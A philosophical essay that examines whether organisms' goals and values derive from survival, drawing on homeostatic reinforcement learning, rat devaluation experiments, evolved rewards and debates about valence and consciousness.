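The theorem depends on giving every task equal weight. Bennett (2023) defends this in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* by arguing that any other distribution would mean the environment "prefers" some goals to others.

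I don't think a regularity in the environment implies a preference. Fire burns animals everywhere, which makes some tasks far more common than others, but nobody would say that the environment prefers those tasks.

The uniform prior is also a strange assumption for a theory of learning. If every combination of unseen statements is equally likely, each unseen statement has an even chance of being correct, whatever has happened before. An animal that had safely eaten red berries from a hundred bushes would have no reason to expect the berries on the next bush to be safe. It could use its history to rule out policies that had failed, but not to predict new cases.

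Equal weight also depends on how a body divides up the world. If it can only tell blue berries from others and gives each category equal weight, blue gets a half. If it can also tell red from yellow, blue gets a third. According to Bennett, no two organisms have the same vocabulary, so tasks that are equally likely for one may not be for another.

Bennett and colleagues offer a better defence when they say that natural selection shapes the vocabulary so that weak policies are likely to be fit. An animal whose ancestors needed to tell ripe fruit from rotten may have senses that make the rule for doing so easy to express. Preferring weak policies could then work well in a structured world, because the body's categories already reflect some of that structure.

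But this defence relies on evolution to supply what the uniform prior leaves out, and evolution may not have done so for new conditions. A turtle hatchling can detect a bright horizon, but if nothing in its body distinguishes moonlight on the sea from hotel lights, it can't express the policy it needs, and no method of choosing between policies will help.

### What survivors' records leave out

An organism that survives by luck can learn to repeat what kept it alive. If the 300 or so animals that survived by happening to step toward the food choose at random again, only about 100 will survive the next time. But if each animal repeats what it did last time, all of them will. So learning can make past survival affect later behaviour within a single lifetime, as selection does over generations.

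Repetition works here because every other action would have been fatal. But survivors can also repeat something dangerous. Suppose an animal has a one in ten chance of dying each time it crosses a frozen lake. If 100 animals each try to cross ten times, about 35 will survive, and each survivor will remember ten safe crossings. Those crossings are some evidence that the ice is safe, since ten in a row are about three times as likely on safe ice as on this lake, but the next crossing is just as dangerous as the first. Anyone who learned about the lake only from the survivors would hear of about 350 safe crossings and no deaths.

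A preference for weak policies could make this worse. "Crosses ice" is a weaker policy than "crosses this lake in January", so an animal that has been lucky on one lake may try others.

Another problem with Bennett's formal account is that the learner knows which outputs were correct in each past situation and treats all others as incorrect, whereas an animal knows only what it did. Suppose the foraging animal was one step from food with four units of energy and moved toward the food. It could also have safely waited or walked away, but both would count as mistakes in its record. A policy that matches this record exactly must forbid those actions, but a policy that matches all fit behaviour must allow them, so no policy can match both. To learn successfully by Bennett's definition, the animal would need to have tried every survivable action in each situation it had met. The revised proof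 avoids the problem by assuming that some policy is correct for both tasks.

If we relaxed the definition so that the record showed only that certain actions were safe, and implied nothing about the rest, the policy that permits everything would fit every record. That policy is also the weakest, so an animal that followed Bennett's rule would always choose it and learn nothing from its past.

To avoid both outcomes, an animal needs some examples of what *not* to do. Bennett and colleagues allow for these by including reflexes that natural selection has built in, so an animal need not start with a policy that permits everything. They also let an organism forget episodes that conflict with an otherwise good policy, which could help if it once survived a foolish risk. But a narrow escape may be the most useful thing it could remember, and they don't explain how it would know which episodes to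 forget.

Ashby's warnings could supply the missing examples. If an animal falls through thin ice and struggles out, the fall in its body temperature towards the limit is a sign that something went wrong. Pain and nausea can also mark an action as a mistake without killing the animal. If the animal remembers what it was doing when the warning came, it can rule out that action in future, instead of searching at random as the homeostat does.

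An animal that learns in this way depends on inherited warnings. If a poison causes no discomfort until it kills, Ashby's alarm does not go off in time, and only the animals that happen to survive the poison remember eating it. An animal might still learn to avoid the poison by watching others die.

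## How bodily needs become particular wants

Hunger can signal that an animal's energy is low, but it doesn't specify what the animal should do about it. A laboratory rat may be able to get a food pellet by pressing the left-hand lever in its cage. None of its ancestors ever pressed a lever, but after some practice the rat goes straight to this one when it is hungry. Step 5 of the argument has to explain how a general, inherited need produces such a specific aim.

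In his classic 1943 account, the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that every need adds to a single general drive, and that an animal tends to repeat whatever it did just before the drive fell. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe how psychologists tested this by swapping one need for another. Animals that had learned a response while hungry kept performing it when they were thirsty instead, and even a mild electric shock could sustain the response. But one need could replace another only to a limited extent, so hunger and thirst cannot simply be two sources of the same drive.

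### Reward as a fall in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned Hull's idea into a mathematical model. Each bodily variable has a set point, which is its ideal value. The drive, D, measures how far the variables are from their set points, and the reward for any outcome is the amount by which D falls:

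reward = D before − D after.

Suppose energy is the only variable, D is the square of its deviation from the set point, and a meal raises a rat's energy by one unit. If the rat has a deficit of 4, the meal lowers D from 16 to 9 and is worth 7. If the deficit is 2, the same meal lowers D from 4 to 1 and is worth only 3. If there is no deficit, the meal takes the rat one unit past its set point, so D rises from 0 to 1 and the meal is worth −1.

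The rat then learns which actions bring such rewards. It starts with an estimate of what each action is worth, and after each attempt it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it received. If a pellet is always worth 7 and the estimate moves a fifth of the way each time, the value of pressing the lever rises from 0 to 1.4, then to 2.52, and gradually approaches 7. The rat is more likely to choose actions with higher estimates, so it comes to press the lever more and scratch at the walls less. If pulling a chain had delivered the food instead, the same hunger would have led it to pull the chain.

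A set point can also favour one behaviour where the limits on survival allow several. The foraging animal on its track could stay on the food forever or keep walking two steps away and two steps back. Suppose its set point is 4 units of energy. If it stays on the food, D is always 0. If it walks, it ends the four turns of each trip with 3, 2, 1 and 4 units, so D is 1, 4, 9 and then 0. The rewards are −1, −3, −5 and +9, which add up to 0. A learner that weighted all rewards equally would therefore have no reason to prefer staying to walking.

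Keramati and Gutkin avoid this result by assuming that animals discount rewards, giving them less weight the later they come. If each turn of delay takes 10 per cent off a reward, one trip is worth about −1.2, while sitting still is worth 0. They prove a general version for all courses of action that end at the set point:

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive.

D₀ is the drive at the start, and γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in this example. Since D₀ is the same whatever the animal does, the course of action that earns the most reward is also the one that keeps the drive lowest. If γ is 1, the last term disappears and all courses of action earn the same reward.

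### What the model explains

Experimenters can measure how much a rat wants something by raising the number of lever presses needed to get it until the rat gives up. Rats keep pressing longer for larger rewards and when they are hungrier, as the model implies.

Needs also compete. For example, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. The model reproduces this competition if D has a suitable shape, such as the square root of (hunger⁴ + thirst⁴), which equals hunger squared when the rat isn't thirsty. The meal that cuts hunger from 4 to 3 is still worth 7 to a rat that isn't thirsty, but only about 4.3 to a rat whose thirst is also 4.

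The model explains better than Hull's theory how animals prepare for a need that hasn't yet arisen. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive signal, and the fall in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Hull's theory couldn't explain why an animal would move away from its set point before any need arose, but in the model a small deviation now can be worthwhile if it prevents a larger one later.

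These findings all predate the model, and Keramati and Gutkin chose the shape of D partly to fit them, so the findings are weaker evidence for the model than successful predictions would be.

Staying close to a set point is also different from staying alive. Suppose a rat is 4 units short of energy, and D is the square of its deficit. A guaranteed meal of 2 units lowers D from 16 to 4, so it is worth 12. An even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth 8 on average, so the model rat takes the guaranteed meal. This is usually sensible. But if the rat will die overnight unless its deficit is 1 or less, it will die if it takes the guaranteed meal, while the gamble gives it an even chance of living. The formula misses this because D rises smoothly with the deficit and doesn't include the threshold at which the rat dies.

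Keramati and Gutkin consider how an animal could learn to avoid fatal states without visiting them. In their simulation, a learner that knows nothing starts 30 units from its set point and moves one unit up or down at each trial. It is unlikely to take many wrong steps in a row by chance, and each one makes it less likely to repeat the mistake. One simulated animal never got more than 40 units from the set point in a million trials, and the one that strayed furthest among 100,000 others reached 61. But the simulation did not include death, and if 50 units had been fatal, the animal that reached 61 would have died. The method also would not help the foraging animal when it has no energy to spare, because its first wrong step dooms it.

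### Taste and later tests

A rat can't wait for digestion to find out how much a pellet has reduced its hunger. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that it estimates the effect from the food's taste, smell and feel. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs, even though both routes quenched their thirst equally well. Their thirst had produced a want for water they could taste, and taste is a marker in Hill and colleagues' sense. Taste can mislead, as when rats work for saccharin, which contains no calories.

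Experience can correct an animal's sense of which tastes signal nutrients. Burton and Balleine report that rats become keener on a taste after experimenters pair it with a nutrient the rats lack, even when the nutrient goes directly into the stomach or a vein.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) tested the model using salt. Rats normally avoid very salty water, but they drink it eagerly when their bodies lack sodium. Duriez and colleagues fitted the model to the drinking choices of such rats. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine, a chemical messenger, signals prediction errors, which are the differences between expected and actual reward. The researchers therefore compared the model's prediction errors with earlier dopamine measurements. In five rats that lacked sodium,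 the first five squirts of salty water triggered more dopamine release than the next five, and the model's prediction errors shrank in the same way. A lithium salt that tastes like sodium but does nothing for the deficit also triggered dopamine release, while a potassium salt did not.

This support is encouraging but modest, because there were few rats and the lithium result follows almost directly from the assumption that lithium and sodium taste the same. A better test would be to check whether rats lacking sodium soon stop drinking the lithium solution if they can get nothing else, as the model predicts.

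*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews further evidence that an animal's needs alter its dopamine responses. Gutkin also co-wrote the original model and the salt study, so the review isn't an independent assessment. It mentions a simulation by Dulberg and colleagues in which each need had its own learner and the learners competed to control the animal's behavior. This arrangement worked well in complex environments, which supports Heylighen's view that an animal can manage its needs without combining them into a single score.

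### What a rat knows about its food

A rat might press a lever to get food, or the sight of the lever might simply make it press. Psychologists count only the first as goal-directed. Burton and Balleine define goal-directed actions as those controlled by "the encoding of their causal consequences and the value of those consequences". So the rat's press is goal-directed only if the rat has learned that pressing produces this particular food and presses because it values that food now.

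Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a test for this in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind free. The experimenters then made the rats dislike one of the two foods by following it with an injection that made them ill. When the rats returned to the lever, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than those that disliked the free food.

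The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats could not learn from the test itself that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was bad. If training had only strengthened a tendency to press, the illness would not have changed how much they pressed.

Researchers can also lower the value of a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press two levers, each for a different food. After filling up on one food, they pressed its lever less than the other in a test that again provided no food. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats this as the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. The animal has to press less the first time it is tested, before it can learn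 from the new result.

A bacterium would presumably fail such a test, since Adler's *E. coli* kept responding to chemicals they couldn't use. It is also doubtful that a rat has survival as a goal in this strict sense, because it would need to have learned that eating keeps it alive, and to eat because it values being alive. No experimenter could check this by making life worthless to the rat and seeing whether it stopped eating. Step 4 must therefore use "goal" in a looser sense than the one that applies to the rat and its food.

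In 1992, Bernard Balleine asked whether rats know that food is worth more to them when they are hungry. According to *Animal emotion*, he trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a new food, either protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. He then made some of them hungry and tested them without food. The hungry rats pressed more than the others only if they had previously eaten the new food while hungry. They had to learn how good the food was when they were hungry before hunger made them value it more.

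Young rats may have to learn that food relieves hunger. Burton and Balleine describe an experiment in which young rats that went without food for the first time ate too little afterwards to make up for it, although they soon learned to eat more. In another, hungry rat pups looked for food only if they had eaten while hungry before. Thirsty pups likewise looked for water only if they had drunk it while thirsty before.

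Balleine's result is good evidence for step 5, because a need produced a particular want only after the right experience. But it is hard to reconcile with either version of Keramati and Gutkin's model. In one version, the rat predicts what an action will bring and uses its present hunger to work out the reward. A rat that knew what the lever delivered and how the food affected it should have pressed more as soon as it was hungry. In the other version, the rat only stores a value for pressing in each bodily state. Eating the food while hungry, away from the lever, should have made no difference, because the rat had not yet pressed the lever while hungry.

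A defender could reply that a rat has to be hungry to learn how well a food relieves hunger. Duriez and colleagues model part of this learning, since their simulated rats learn what a drink does to the body. But in their equations, a drink has the same effect on the body's sodium whether or not the rat lacks sodium, so a rat with no deficit could learn that effect just as well.

### How evolution sets what is rewarding

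The model takes the set points as given. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* points out that the environment doesn't assign a value even to food or water. Evolution presumably gave animals internal ways of valuing things that helped their ancestors.

David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this process in 1991. Their creatures lived in a world of plants and predators, and each inherited two neural networks. One rated situations as good or bad and stayed the same for life. The other chose actions and changed with experience to reach better-rated situations. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced without anyone scoring their behavior, while others starved or were killed by predators. Selection therefore acted on what the creatures found rewarding, and each creature learned during its life how to get it. Populations that could both evolve and learn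 tended to last longer than those that could only evolve.

In one long-lived population, selection at first preserved the genes that made plants rewarding. Later it preserved genes that made the creatures approach plants from birth. Because the creatures no longer had to learn to approach plants, finding them rewarding mattered less, and the genes for it began to drift.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto gave a simulated learner many different sets of rewards and measured its fitness with each. In one world, fitness was the number of time steps during which the learner wasn't hungry. Food and water were in different places, and the learner couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The rewards that led to the highest fitness favoured not being thirsty as well as not being hungry, although thirst itself didn't count towards fitness.

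In another world, food came only in boxes and did not appear until halfway through the learner's life. Learners did best if they found opening boxes rewarding from the start, because they already knew how to get the food when it appeared.

Rewarding fitness alone worked less well because the learner had a short life and limited abilities. It could have discovered that drinking led to eating, but that would have taken time. So even a learner with the best possible rewards for fitness may want things other than fitness. If the boxes stayed empty for good, it would still find opening them rewarding, much like an animal in an evolutionary trap.

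These simulations show that such wants can arise, but not how often they do in nature. Singh, Lewis and Barto also used an automatic search instead of natural selection and chose the fitness score themselves.

### Habits that outlast their reward

Adams reported in 1982 that long training could change the result of the illness test. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed the lever less after the food had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. Psychologists call this continued pressing a habit. Burton and Balleine define a habit as an action elicited by particular stimuli because past reinforcement has tied it to them. A rat with this habit presses when it sees the lever, even if it would no longer eat the food.

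An animal may sometimes fail to respond to devaluation because it hasn't yet learned exactly what its action produces, rather than because long training has made the action a habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017) compared rats that had trained for 2, 8 or 16 days. Devaluing the food reduced pressing only in the rats trained for 8 days. The rats trained for 2 days also kept pressing, though they can hardly have formed a habit by then.

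The evidence that longer training creates habits in people is mixed. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised a task for longer kept responding for a snack even after they had just eaten their fill of it. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five experiments in which extra training failed to produce such habits. People do have habits outside the laboratory, such as reaching for a light switch during a power cut. A few sessions of practice may be too little to create them, or people may pay closer attention when they know someone is testing them.

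By psychologists' definition, a rat that presses a lever out of habit is no longer pursuing an aim, since the value of the result no longer affects what it does. Pressing the lever has therefore not become an aim in itself. Habits show that behaviour can continue without the want that once produced it, but they don't show that a want can continue without the need behind it.

### Wanting without need

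Brain stimulation gives better evidence of such a want. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered in 1954 that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a weak electric current into certain parts of their own brains. Rats would even cross an electrified floor to reach the lever. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague gave hungry rats a short period each day to press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some rats chose the stimulation so often that they starved.

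Keramati and Gutkin's model can describe this with a term they added to account for overeating. They suggest that very tasty food brings an extra reward, T, which doesn't depend on need. Suppose each mouthful adds one unit of energy and T is 3. The first mouthful past the set point is worth −1 + 3 = 2, so the rat eats it. The second is worth −3 + 3 = 0, and any more would be unpleasant, so the rat stops after eating a little too much.

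An electric current adds no energy, so it leaves D unchanged. Every press is worth T, and the rat never gets full. If T is 10, stimulation is worth more than a one-unit meal until the deficit reaches 6, when the meal is worth 36 − 25 = 11. A starving rat should therefore eventually turn to food, unless T is so large that the rat dies first. But the formula doesn't explain the extra reward, because T stands for whatever part of a reward the body's needs cannot account for.

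The current probably acts on parts of the brain that normally help make food and other useful things rewarding. Selection presumably favoured those parts because they helped animals survive and breed. The rat's want therefore originates in useful behaviour, but satisfying it doesn't help the rat survive and can even kill it. The case is very artificial, though, since no rat would meet such a lever in the wild.

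### Goals in a web of habits

Barandiaran and Rama think that behaviour can have standards of its own without anyone interfering with the brain. In their account, a habit sustains itself because each repetition strengthens the nerves, muscles and surroundings that support it. They say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but an animal's habits also support one another, forming a web that can hold together or fall apart. They think the highest goal of behaviour is to maintain this web, which depends on the living body but is distinct from it.

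A particular goal constrains many of these habits at once. In the main example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The fridge and pantry have none, and the nearby shop doesn't stock the right brand, so the person gets some from a café and then goes back to look for the glass. Tap water would have quenched the thirst, but the rest of the goal comes from the person's tastes, memories and idea of themselves.

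On this account, how a system responds to failure helps to show whether its behaviour has a goal. The person in the example tries one place after another. If they had kept opening the same empty fridge, they would merely have been repeating an action. This usefully adds to Nagel's tests, because it allows a system to have a goal that it never reaches.

Barandiaran and Rama apply their account to a mistake that babies make at about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby reaches for A. Babies are more likely to make this mistake if they have found the toy at A more times. They also look at the people around them more after a wrong search, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the baby is trying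 to get the toy but reaches for A out of habit.

This seems a good description of how a habit and a goal can conflict. It doesn't show that the baby's highest goal is to maintain a web of habits, because a conflict between two kinds of memory would explain the mistake just as well.

It is also unclear how the web relates to the body. A smoker's habit may fit with their coffee, their breaks at work and their friendships, so that each helps to keep the others going. Smoking then succeeds by the standard of maintaining the web but fails by the standard of maintaining the body. Barandiaran and Rama note that bodily processes can strongly influence behaviour, but they do not address how the body's standards carry over into it. Until someone explains this, their account better supports the view that an organism has two sources of goals than the view that all its goals come from staying alive.

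### Whether learned aims become independent

Devaluation suggests that we can test whether an aim still depends on a need by satisfying the need in another way and seeing whether the aim disappears. A rat that has eaten its fill of pellets presses less for them, so its aim is still tied to hunger. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that many adult human motives are not tied to needs in this way, and he called these motives functionally autonomous. One of his examples was a former sailor who longs for the sea. The sailor may first have gone to sea to earn a living, but the longing continues after he no longer needs the money.

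The longing may well still derive from survival, as a defender of the survival argument can say, because the sailor would never have acquired it without needing to eat. But that explains only how the longing began, not what the sailor wants now.

Another reply is to treat aims like the sailor's as needs with their own set points. According to Yoshida and colleagues, Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people set themselves financial targets and find it rewarding to get closer to them. The formula for reward works as well for savings as for blood sugar. But someone who has £900,000 and wants £1 million is in no danger of dying from the shortfall. If any target can count as a set point, the model describes wanting in general and no longer connects it with staying alive.

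The case is stronger for social contact. Yoshida and colleagues cite recent work on a brain circuit that appears to regulate an animal's social contact much as other circuits regulate hunger. An animal that depends on its group for safety could need company in nearly the same way it needs food. Keramati and Gutkin were more cautious in 2014, limiting their theory to rewards that the body has a system for regulating and leaving social rewards and novelty for later work. They also accepted that reproduction sometimes overrides the body's stability, as when parents sacrifice themselves for their young.

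People can also have aims that extend beyond their own lives. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* contrasts a bacterium, which follows nearby sugar, with a person who works to stabilise the world's food prices over the coming century. That person will die before the century ends, so most of what they hope to achieve can't help them survive.

Perhaps a person can care about food prices in the next century only because evolution gave their ancestors an ability to plan that helped them find food. If so, survival or reproduction helps explain why people can care about the next century. It doesn't follow that this person cares about food prices in order to stay alive, and they might go on caring even if their work on the problem put their life at risk.

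## Whether staying alive is good for the organism, and whether it is felt

While a patient is under general anaesthetic, the kidneys go on adjusting the water in the blood, and the operation may be very good for the patient, who feels nothing. The rats that starved while stimulating their own brains are a contrasting case. The current presumably felt good to them, but it wasn't good for them. These cases separate three claims that writers on survival often run together:

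- An organism tends to stay alive.
- Staying alive is good for it.
- It feels that good, for example as relief when it drinks.

Biologists can test whether an organism tends to stay alive by disturbing it and watching whether it recovers. The same observations don't show that recovering is good for the organism, or that it feels anything. The word "valence" makes the difference easy to miss, because some writers use it for any state that attracts or repels an organism, and others only for states that feel pleasant or unpleasant.

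### What the marble lacks

Bedau thinks that a marble in a bowl has no goal because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. He tests this by imagining cases where the same motion does benefit someone. In one, a creature has an organ containing a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and the creature keeps its balance as long as the marble-like object stays at the bottom. The object's return to the bottom now seems to serve a goal. A marble's return also seems to serve a goal when someone puts the marble in a bowl on a table to find out whether the table is steady.

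A critic could say the difference arises because the marble has become part of a more complicated system. Bedau replies that a solar system with many planets, moons and comets might also contain something that always settles back to rest, yet nothing in it need have a goal. But the solar system makes no use of the thing that settles, whereas the creature's body must respond to the marble's position to stay upright. A balancing robot that nobody wanted would be a better test, because Bedau would presumably say that its balancing had no goal, while a cyberneticist would say that it had one.

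According to Bedau, for X to be good for Y, Y must have interests of its own, these must not depend on how anyone else values Y, and X must promote them or be part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant presumably has no attitude towards water. On this account, helping something persist is not enough to be good for it. The vortex in a draining bath needs a constant supply of water to persist, but Bedau denies that the water is good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests.

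He doesn't explain why a plant has interests and a vortex has none. He says that would take a theory of value, and relies instead on the fact that most people seem to agree about such cases. An organisational theorist could point out that the plant builds its own roots and leaves, while the vortex made neither the bath nor the plughole. This difference is real, but it doesn't by itself explain why a thing that builds its own parts can be better or worse off.

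The reasoning can also become circular. If an organism's goals depend on what is good for it, we can't work out what is good for it from its goals. Bedau replies that his account of goals doesn't require us to define the good that way, and that two ideas can help explain each other even when neither is more basic. That is a fair defence of his account, but it doesn't help the survival argument, which is supposed to derive a goal from the limits on survival without assuming that survival is good.

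### Whether viability is enough

Many defenders of the argument would say that Bedau asks for too much. Heylighen calls a condition positive if it helps an organism keep producing itself and negative if it threatens this, and he says this distinction is the origin of value. On this view, when the foraging animal is three steps from food with three units of energy, the fact that anything else will kill it fully explains why walking towards the food is good for it.

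On this view, experiments can test claims about what is good or bad for an organism. For example, acid is bad for a fungus whether or not anybody has discovered the fungus. Bedau accepts much of this. He says investigators can find out whether a plant is healthy the same way they find out other facts about nature, and that most of the controversy over facts and values concerns ethical values such as justice.

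However, a standard doesn't by itself give anything a reason to meet it. We could judge a bonfire by whether it stays alight, but that wouldn't make burning good for the fire. J. Baird Callicott, whom Bedau quotes, thinks observers project all value onto nature, so without consciousness there would be no good or evil.

If a defender avoids this dispute by stipulating that "good for an organism" means "helps to keep it alive", then "staying alive is good for the organism" means only that staying alive helps to keep it alive, which is trivial and doesn't support the idea that survival has value. To claim more, the defender needs a meaning of "good" that allows survival not to be good. A meaning that included reproduction would qualify, since the male antechinus's fatal mating season could then be good for him.

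### Interests of organisms and artefacts

Biocentrist ethicists also need plants and fungi to have a good of their own, because they want us to consider that good when we decide how to treat these organisms. Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, derive it from natural selection. Selection favoured a tree's roots for absorbing water, so absorbing water is one of the tree's ends. On their account, "good for the tree" means "promotes the tree's ends" rather than "helps to keep the tree alive".

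Manufacturers also select features for what they do. Makers of chef's knives kept the curved blade because it lets the cook rock the knife back and forth. Basl and Sandler accept that artefacts therefore also have a good of their own. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, objects that when we call washing a knife by hand "good for the knife", we normally mean only that it keeps the knife working well.

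One could reply that a knife gets its purpose from people, whereas a tree's purposes are its own. Basl and Sandler answer with organisms that people have designed or bred. A broken leg is bad for a sheep even if farmers bred its ancestors for their own use. Similarly, a child's ambitions are the child's own even if parents influenced them.

Another option is to count only natural selection as a source of interests, but this would deny interests to a bacterium that engineers had designed from scratch. It could also grant interests to clay, which nobody thinks has them. Moosavi cites Bedau's point that the crystals that form clay replicate, and that populations of them can meet the conditions for natural selection.

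According to Moosavi, Basl later argued that interests of this kind carry no moral weight, whether they belong to machines or to plants. He imagined the last woman on Earth and thought she would do nothing wrong if she destroyed her remaining artefacts before she died. Moosavi replies that we would judge the case the same way if the artefacts had no interests at all, so the case can't show that they have interests that don't matter.

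Her main objection is that the history of a trait can explain why it exists without making its effects good for anything. She borrows an example from Bedau in which a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that holds it there, though staying there does the stick no good. She thinks organisational theories have the same weakness, because a loop of causes that keeps a heart in existence doesn't show that anything benefits from it.

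We can also easily be wrong about what benefits from a function. An animal's eyes are for seeing, but the animal benefits from seeing, not its eyes.

This objection seems right. It shows that neither selection nor self-maintenance is enough to prove that anything is good for a tree, though some things may still be. Moosavi prefers to treat claims about function as evaluative from the start, rather than derive them from causes alone. She thinks this keeps artefacts out, though she admits that her version is less ambitious. Her approach could rescue the survival argument, but the argument would then have to start from a standard, when it was supposed to explain where the standard comes from.

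Other philosophers, such as Peter Singer, hold that only a being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests. If they are right, survival can't be good for an organism that can't feel, so we have to determine which organisms can feel before we can say which ones benefit from staying alive.

### From valence to experience

Bennett and colleagues try to reach feeling by starting from survival. Their argument, put in order, is roughly this:

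1. Natural selection leaves organisms that some states attract and other states repel. This attraction and repulsion is valence.
2. An organism doesn't start out with ideas of objects. If it learns, it sorts the world according to what causes good or bad valence.
3. An organism with many cells has many attractions and repulsions at once. Hunger and thirst can be equally strong overall and still differ in their underlying pattern.
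4. Such a pattern is a quality, and processing information in this way is necessarily qualitative.
5. An organism that can tell the effects of its own actions from other events has a "first-order self". This self accompanies everything the organism does, and there is something it is like to be that organism.
6. To report an experience, an organism must also model how others see it, which requires a first-order self. So nothing could do all that a conscious human does and feel nothing.

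The first three steps are mostly claims about behaviour and its causes, and are fairly plausible. For instance, glucose can attract a single-celled organism that has no category for glucose, sweetness or hunger.

Step 4 moves from "selection favours this state" to "this state has a felt quality". The change is hard to notice because "quality" can mean a difference in kind or a difference in how something feels. A car's fuel and oil warning lights differ in kind because they have different causes and require different responses, but that is no reason to think the car feels two kinds of discomfort. An animal's signals are far richer and interact far more, but steps 1 to 3 don't explain why this would turn a signal into a feeling.

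Bennett and colleagues similarly write that being alive is "intrinsically good" for living systems, and then describe the process of staying alive as a basic form of experience. Within a few sentences, they go from saying that an organism tends to survive to saying that it benefits from survival and then that it experiences it.

Functionalists would deny that step 4 has a gap. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, so a state that signals low energy, competes with thirst and makes the animal look for food may be felt hunger. Bennett and colleagues hold this view themselves, arguing that nobody could copy all of a person's dispositions and leave out the feelings. On this view, asking what turns the role into a feeling is like asking what makes a gas hot after describing the motion of its molecules.

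This is the best defence of step 4, but it depends on which role is the right one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description they treat as critical: outward behaviour, computation, a system's internal causal structure, the living organism, or the organism together with its environment. Someone who chooses computation can agree that hunger is nothing more than its role and still deny that being alive has anything to do with feeling it. Bennett and colleagues' argument works only if the role has to belong to a living body. Selection can explain why animals have states that play this role, but not which level of description matters for feeling.

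### Bacteria and plants

The argument is also inconsistent about simple organisms. Bennett and colleagues rank things from rocks to humans and place the start of felt experience at about the housefly. They say that there is nothing it is like to be a jellyfish or a nematode worm, although both can learn. Yet elsewhere in the paper they say that *all* living systems, which would include jellyfish and worms, experience the world through their bodies, and that there is something it is like to do so even during sleep.

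They exclude the worm because it seems to have no first-order self. When starving, the nematode *C. elegans* moves more but searches at random, whereas a bee or an ant can go back to food it found earlier. This is good evidence that the worm is worse at finding its way, but much weaker evidence about whether starving feels like anything to it.

If every living thing feels, then so does a bacterium, which is hard to accept because its response to glucose is a fixed reaction. If feeling instead requires a first-order self, then staying alive isn't enough, and the organism must also keep track of its own actions, as a fly must to tell whether it has moved or its surroundings have. But a stabilised video camera does something similar when it measures its own shaking and corrects the picture. Bennett and colleagues could reply that nothing attracts or repels the camera, so it has no valence. That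 is true, but they would then have to explain why valence and self-tracking produce feeling together when neither does so alone.

Plants don't appear in the ranking. A tree has a vast number of cells and has to divide its resources between roots, leaves and seeds, so it seems to have the many competing demands of step 3. It is much less clear whether anything in it amounts to a first-order self.

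Ciaunica has since drawn a distinction that would remove the contradiction. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, separate living through events from the felt quality of experience. A patient who loses a toe under anaesthetic lives through the loss without feeling it at the time. They compare living through events to a pool of water and felt qualities to waves on its surface, since a pool can exist without waves but not the other way round. If so, a bacterium could live through starvation without feeling hungry.

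Given this distinction, an organism's survival no longer shows that it feels anything. But Bekkers and Ciaunica use "consciousness" to mean living through events, and they also call this a continuous "feeling of *being*", which brings feeling back without a new argument. They also assume that experience is fundamental and that a living body is how a subject of experience appears from outside. Under this assumption they don't need to derive experience from natural selection, and they offer no derivation to readers who reject it.

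### An end that makes no physical difference

In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami use an example from the philosophy of mind to raise a problem for theories of goals in general. Suppose Sid climbs a hill because he wants to, but also because a complex process in his brain sets his muscles going. If the brain process is sufficient, it is hard to see what the wanting adds. Similarly, if receptors, enzymes and motors account for every run and tumble of a bacterium, a bacterium with a goal would behave exactly like one without, and no measurement could tell them apart.

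They think the problem is especially serious for theories that identify goals with constraints. If constraints fully explain an organism's behaviour, then whatever distinguishes a goal from other constraints, such as the organism's ability to fail to reach it, adds nothing to the explanation. They therefore propose a test called the Participation Criterion. Measurement must be able, in principle, to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour, and the difference can't consist of bodily processes that we can already explain fully without mentioning goals. They conclude that Deacon's autogen doesn't pass this test in its present form.

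The same worry applies to feeling. Selection can favour a state only because of its effects. If a signal of low energy would make an animal look for food just as well without being unpleasant, then selection explains why the animal has the signal but not why the signal is unpleasant.

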